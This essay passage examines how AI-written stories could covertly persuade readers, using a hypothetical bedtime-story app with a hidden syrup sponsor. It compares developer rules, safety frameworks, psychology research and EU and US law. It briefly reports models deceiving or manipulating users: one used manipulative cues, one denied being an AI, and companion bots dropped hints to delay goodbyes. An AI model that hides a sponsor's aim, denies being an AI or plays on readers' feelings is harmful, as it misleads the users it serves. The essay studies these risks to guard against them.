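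In the bedtime story, however, the agenda belongs to the developer, and the document is much more permissive about that. Suppose the story app runs on an OpenAI model. The model should be objective by default, but a user's request for role-play or creative work overrides that default. The rule against lying also covers withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but a developer can override it with an explicit instruction. The model also shouldn't quietly apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked them as confidential. A company could avoid all three restrictions if it writes its line about syrup explicitly enough and marks it as confidential.

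Other parts of the document might still keep the model from writing the story. OpenAI promises not to allow targeted or large-scale manipulation with its models, and its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. But in the closest worked example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to comply even though the user may not know about the instruction.

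OpenAI justifies giving developers this freedom by saying that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. That is plausible for restrictions users notice, such as a recipe app that won't discuss sport, but a parent can't leave an app because of a sponsor they have never heard of.

ChatGPT has stricter rules than other apps that run on the same model. Where people expect objectivity, other companies are not allowed to customise ChatGPT in ways that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions by introducing biases or omissions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company not to use its system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. A bedtime story may therefore be safer in ChatGPT than in one of those apps, although it is debatable whether people expect objectivity from a bedtime story.

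Anthropic sets different limits in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This is close to asking whether readers would reject the influence if they understood it. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so a villain's lies in a requested story don't break them. A developer can give Claude a different name and personality but can't turn it against its users' interests or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. As written, these rules should stop Claude from following the syrup instruction.

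### Politics and companions

The *Model Spec* has a root rule against content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. The rule applies even when people ask the model to change their minds. A 41-year-old father who wants to hear the case against his candidate should get general arguments and information on the subjects he cares about. If the model tailored its persuasion to him, anyone could get tailored persuasion by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

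Under this rule, a model could write Vera's story for the town newspaper but not a version aimed at lonely pensioners. In political chats, the rule probably guards against the smaller danger, since personalisation increased persuasion much less than using many facts did in Hackenburg's experiments. It may make more sense for stories that build their plots around readers' own lives.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a root rule in October 2025 discouraging language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. Under the October text, the model should also not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, and it should answer a goodbye with a goodbye. Jessie, the test companion that "grabbed" people by the arm, would have broken that rule.

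In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". This smaller change may matter as much as larger ones, because similar hints kept people chatting longest in the conversations De Freitas and colleagues studied. OpenAI's notes on the update give no figures for how much the phrasing declined or whether users left sooner.

Teenagers get extra protection under OpenAI's rules. Since December 2025, models have been required to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17, and an update in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relationship a model may form with them. OpenAI also says it takes extra care when a young user asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. These rules address the most dangerous content, but a gentle grandmother character who recommends a product would not obviously break them.

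Written rules are weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its written rules. Gemini 3 Pro still used some manipulative cues when Google DeepMind forbade deception, and an older Claude model, which predates the new constitution, denied being an AI when Gressel and colleagues gave it a human persona. A useful test of the newer rules would be to give each company's model the same hidden instruction about syrup, ask for several hundred bedtime stories, and count how many bottles of syrup appear in them.

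### Treating persuasion as a dangerous capability

Developers also have frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to test for. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion, leaving it to be handled through the *Model Spec*, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

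Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that this was "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An unnamed AI safety researcher outside the company replied that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion and that the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

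The risk is hard to measure, as the size of Google DeepMind's experiments suggests, but it isn't necessarily small. Terms of service also work only if somebody notices a violation, and users of the story app would have little to report. OpenAI could look for violations itself, because it processes the developer's hidden instructions along with the parent's request.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A single slanted bedtime story falls far below that threshold, and writing one doesn't require an exceptionally capable model. These frameworks might prevent a national manipulation campaign, but they weren't designed to detect a sponsor's influence on a children's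 story.

### Warning readers beforehand

According to Moyer-Gusé's theory, stories persuade people partly because they don't notice the attempt. If so, a warning should help, because readers who expect persuasion can prepare objections.

In 2006, the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested whether warnings protect readers from errors in fiction. Students read short stories containing false statements about the world and later answered general-knowledge questions. Warning them that the stories might contain errors didn't reduce the number of errors they repeated. Simpler stories, which left readers more attention to spare, didn't help either. Having students press a key whenever they spotted an error while reading did help, but they still picked up some of the false statements.

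These results are discouraging, but the warnings were general and the errors were isolated facts. If a warning said that a syrup company had paid for the grandmother to be in the story, readers would know exactly what to distrust. An AI label lowers absorption but doesn't give readers that information. Pressing a key while reading isn't practical for someone reading to a child.

A better warning might give readers the facts that the story leaves out. Green and Appel suggest that people whose own experience contradicts a story may start to read it critically, which makes them less absorbed in it. Similarly, a parent who has just heard a pharmacist's advice about six-year-olds might question the spoonful of syrup in the story. Researchers would have to test whether reading a one-sentence fact works as well as having the experience.

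### Practising on weakened examples

Inoculation, named after vaccination, goes further than a warning. It shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and has them practise answering it. The aim is to help them recognise the full-strength version later.

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, reviewed experiments that tried to challenge the narratives extremists use to justify violence. From 2,063 records, they found 19 studies that qualified, 12 of them randomised. Most participants were university or school students. Some studies used inoculation. Others presented an alternative account or told people about an admirable member of the group they had learned to fear.

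Overall, the attempts had a small effect. Inoculation, alternative accounts and admirable examples all reduced risk factors such as hostility to outsiders, while straightforward persuasion had no significant effect. Few studies measured intentions to commit violence, and their results were discouraging. Carthy and colleagues describe this evidence as showing no effect in one place and as inconclusive in another. "Inconclusive" is the safer description because there were so few studies.

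The review also uses "narrative" broadly. In most of the studies, researchers wanted to counter a hostile picture of another group rather than a particular story that participants had just read. So the results offer some support for challenging a settled outlook, such as the idea that outsiders always threaten the home town, but much weaker evidence about protecting a reader from a single absorbing story.

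Online games have made inoculation popular. Players of the best-known one, *Bad News*, learn the tactics of misinformation by using them. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) cites evidence that such games may simply make players more likely to call any news item fake.

Suppose a player judges ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before the game, the player calls six of the false headlines and two of the true ones fake. Afterwards, the figures are eight and four. The player catches two more falsehoods but also rejects two more truths, and so gets 14 out of 20 right both times. Similar training for fiction could teach parents to suspect every grandmother character, including those in harmless stories. It might still be worthwhile if missing a dangerous story did much more harm than distrusting a harmless one, but the benefit would come from caution rather than better judgement.

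### A misinformation game with a plot

Devasia and colleagues tried using stories to teach people about misinformation. Only 11 of the 37 digital misinformation games in an earlier review had a real narrative. Their own escape-room game has two versions with the same puzzles, in which players spot misleading chart titles, judge headlines and pick out AI-generated faces.

In one version, *Euphorigen*, players investigate a drug company's supplement and see a faked video of a doctor claiming that the supplement failed its trials. The other, *Galaxy*, has a plot for online fan communities, and the designers wrote it with fans of a K-pop group. Librarians had asked for versions to suit the different communities they serve.

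The researchers ran 19 sessions with 123 people with an average age of 23. Afterwards they measured transportation and identification and discussed with players how the game related to their own lives. Involvement in fan culture and a habit of sharing posts on social media affected some measures of immersion, which suggests the same lesson may need different stories for different people.

The researchers examined how absorbed players were, what influenced that, and what connections they drew, but not whether they became better at resisting misinformation. Slater and Rouner's theory, which the researchers use, also treats absorption and counterarguing as mutually exclusive, so the players most caught up in the plot may be the least critical while they play. The designers could reply that puzzles keep interrupting the plot and that the discussion comes after it. To test whether the plot helps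 or hinders resistance, researchers could wait a few weeks, then give a new slanted story to these players and to others who solved the same puzzles without a plot.

### Correcting a story afterwards

A correction to a misleading story can state the facts plainly or tell another story. Both can replace the false claim, but a story can also give readers someone else to side with, such as a parent whose child had a bad night after taking syrup. Devasia and colleagues cite research on smoking misinformation in which corrective stories worked better for people who identified strongly with the main character.

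In 2020, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues compared corrections told as stories with plain ones in three preregistered experiments with 2,279 people, keeping the information as similar as they could. They tested corrections to made-up reports of events and to false claims that circulate in real life. The stories were no more effective than the plain corrections, either immediately or two days later.

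These corrections responded to reports and claims rather than absorbing fiction, so a corrective story might still work better than plain facts against a fictional one. Until somebody shows that, plain facts seem the better choice because they are quicker to write and easier to check, and a corrective story can introduce its own slant.

Corrections are hard to get to the reader. A newspaper can correct an article, and doctors can answer a rumour that thousands of people have shared, but when an AI writes a bedtime story for a parent, only the parent and the AI company have seen it. By the time a correction arrived, the parent might not remember that the false belief came from a story.

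### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. A story falls under its main test only if it meets several conditions together.

| What Article 5 requires | The bedtime story |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably yes, if the company ordered the slant and hid the sponsor. Doubtful if the bottle came from a quirk of training. |
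| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable. The parent doesn't know about the sponsor but can still read the label or ask a pharmacist. |
| A decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have taken | Yes, if the story caused the purchase, which is hard to prove for one family. |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No, if the syrup is flavoured water. Probably yes, if it could make a six-year-old seriously ill. |

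The Act's preamble describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to people's health or financial interests, and notes that harm can accumulate over time. One wasted bottle is too small a loss to qualify. It is debatable whether small losses to many families, such as ten thousand wasted bottles, count as significant harm to a group, even if they add up to a large sum. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, which matters when the listener is a child, but this separate ban requires significant harm too.

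So the Act doesn't forbid process harm by itself. If the story bypassed a parent's judgement but wasn't likely to lead to serious harm, the parent has no case under Article 5. A defender of the law could reply that without this threshold, regulators would have to examine every sentimental advertisement, and that the preamble says ordinary, lawful advertising shouldn't count as harmful manipulation.

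An older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, fits the syrup company better. It treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading when this is likely to lead consumers into a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. It applies whether a model or a copywriter wrote the story, and doesn't require significant harm. But it doesn't cover political stories, or slants that aren't used to sell anything.

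### Notices and codes

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Visible labels are compulsory only for text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time to mark their output.

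Most fiction therefore needs no visible label, and no part of Article 50 requires the company to name the sponsor.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose models. Its July 2025 safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. This risk involves strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. A company that signs the code would have good reason to test for hidden persuasion in role-play. But like Google's framework, the code addresses much larger dangers than one slanted story.

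Some American states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that the companion isn't human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to give this notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both states require procedures for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

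Notices may have limited effect, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew attached to a model they knew was a model. A reminder every three hours also doesn't stop a character from dropping a hint to delay a reader's goodbye. For an adult who talks to the grandmother character for ten minutes a night, the law guarantees at most a disclosure that she is a machine, and she can still recommend the syrup.

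### What strict rules would block

Banning emotional persuasion in AI-written stories would be the simplest way to stop models playing on readers' feelings, but many of the blocked stories would be honest. The alternative is to ban hidden aims and invented personas that readers take for real people.

| Story | Ban on emotional content | Ban on hidden aims and invented personas |
|---|---|---|
| A tragedy that the reader asked for | Blocked | Allowed |
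| Satire with made-up statistics | Blocked if it makes readers angry or afraid | Allowed, if readers can tell that it is satire |
| Vera's story, signed by campaigners against the move | Blocked | Allowed |
| A health service's story about a child with measles | Blocked | Allowed, with the service named |
| The syrup story | Perhaps allowed, because it is cheerful | Blocked |
| The Reddit account of a trauma counsellor who never existed | Blocked, along with real counsellors' accounts | Blocked |
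| Small-town homecomings that nobody requested | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on emotional writing works poorly because emotion is a poor sign of manipulation. It would stop public health workers from using the persuasive stories that Chu hopes will encourage vaccination, and it would block many of the stories that researchers use against extremist propaganda. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a kind of agenda, because it supports the status quo. In the library dispute, a model that refused to write anything moving would favour the side with the stronger numerical case.

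The *Model Spec* handles satire more sensibly. In its example, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model should supply them because the user has no reasonable expectation that they are true. But this protects only the user who made the request. If the article circulates without its headline, later readers may well expect the statistics to be true. Whoever removed the headline has then deceived them, and a rule for models can't do much about that.

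Banning hidden aims could also restrict legitimate fiction. Novelists often have purposes they don't announce, and readers already know that novelists express opinions in their work, so a writer who wants help with a quietly anti-war novel shouldn't have to put a notice on the cover. The ban would have to cover only instructions or payments from a third party that the reader doesn't know about and would probably object to. Likewise, a ban on invented personas shouldn't stop somebody from practising a difficult conversation with a character they know is fictional. The composite parents in the school-zoning stories are a harder case because the invented narrators described real experiences.

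Even a well-drafted ban would not cover Vera's newspaper story, which has an open aim but leaves out Leo. Leo's father can at least reply to it, because he knows who wrote it and can read it. To reply to the syrup story, the parent would need the company to disclose the sponsor, or a regulator with the power to read the app's hidden instructions.
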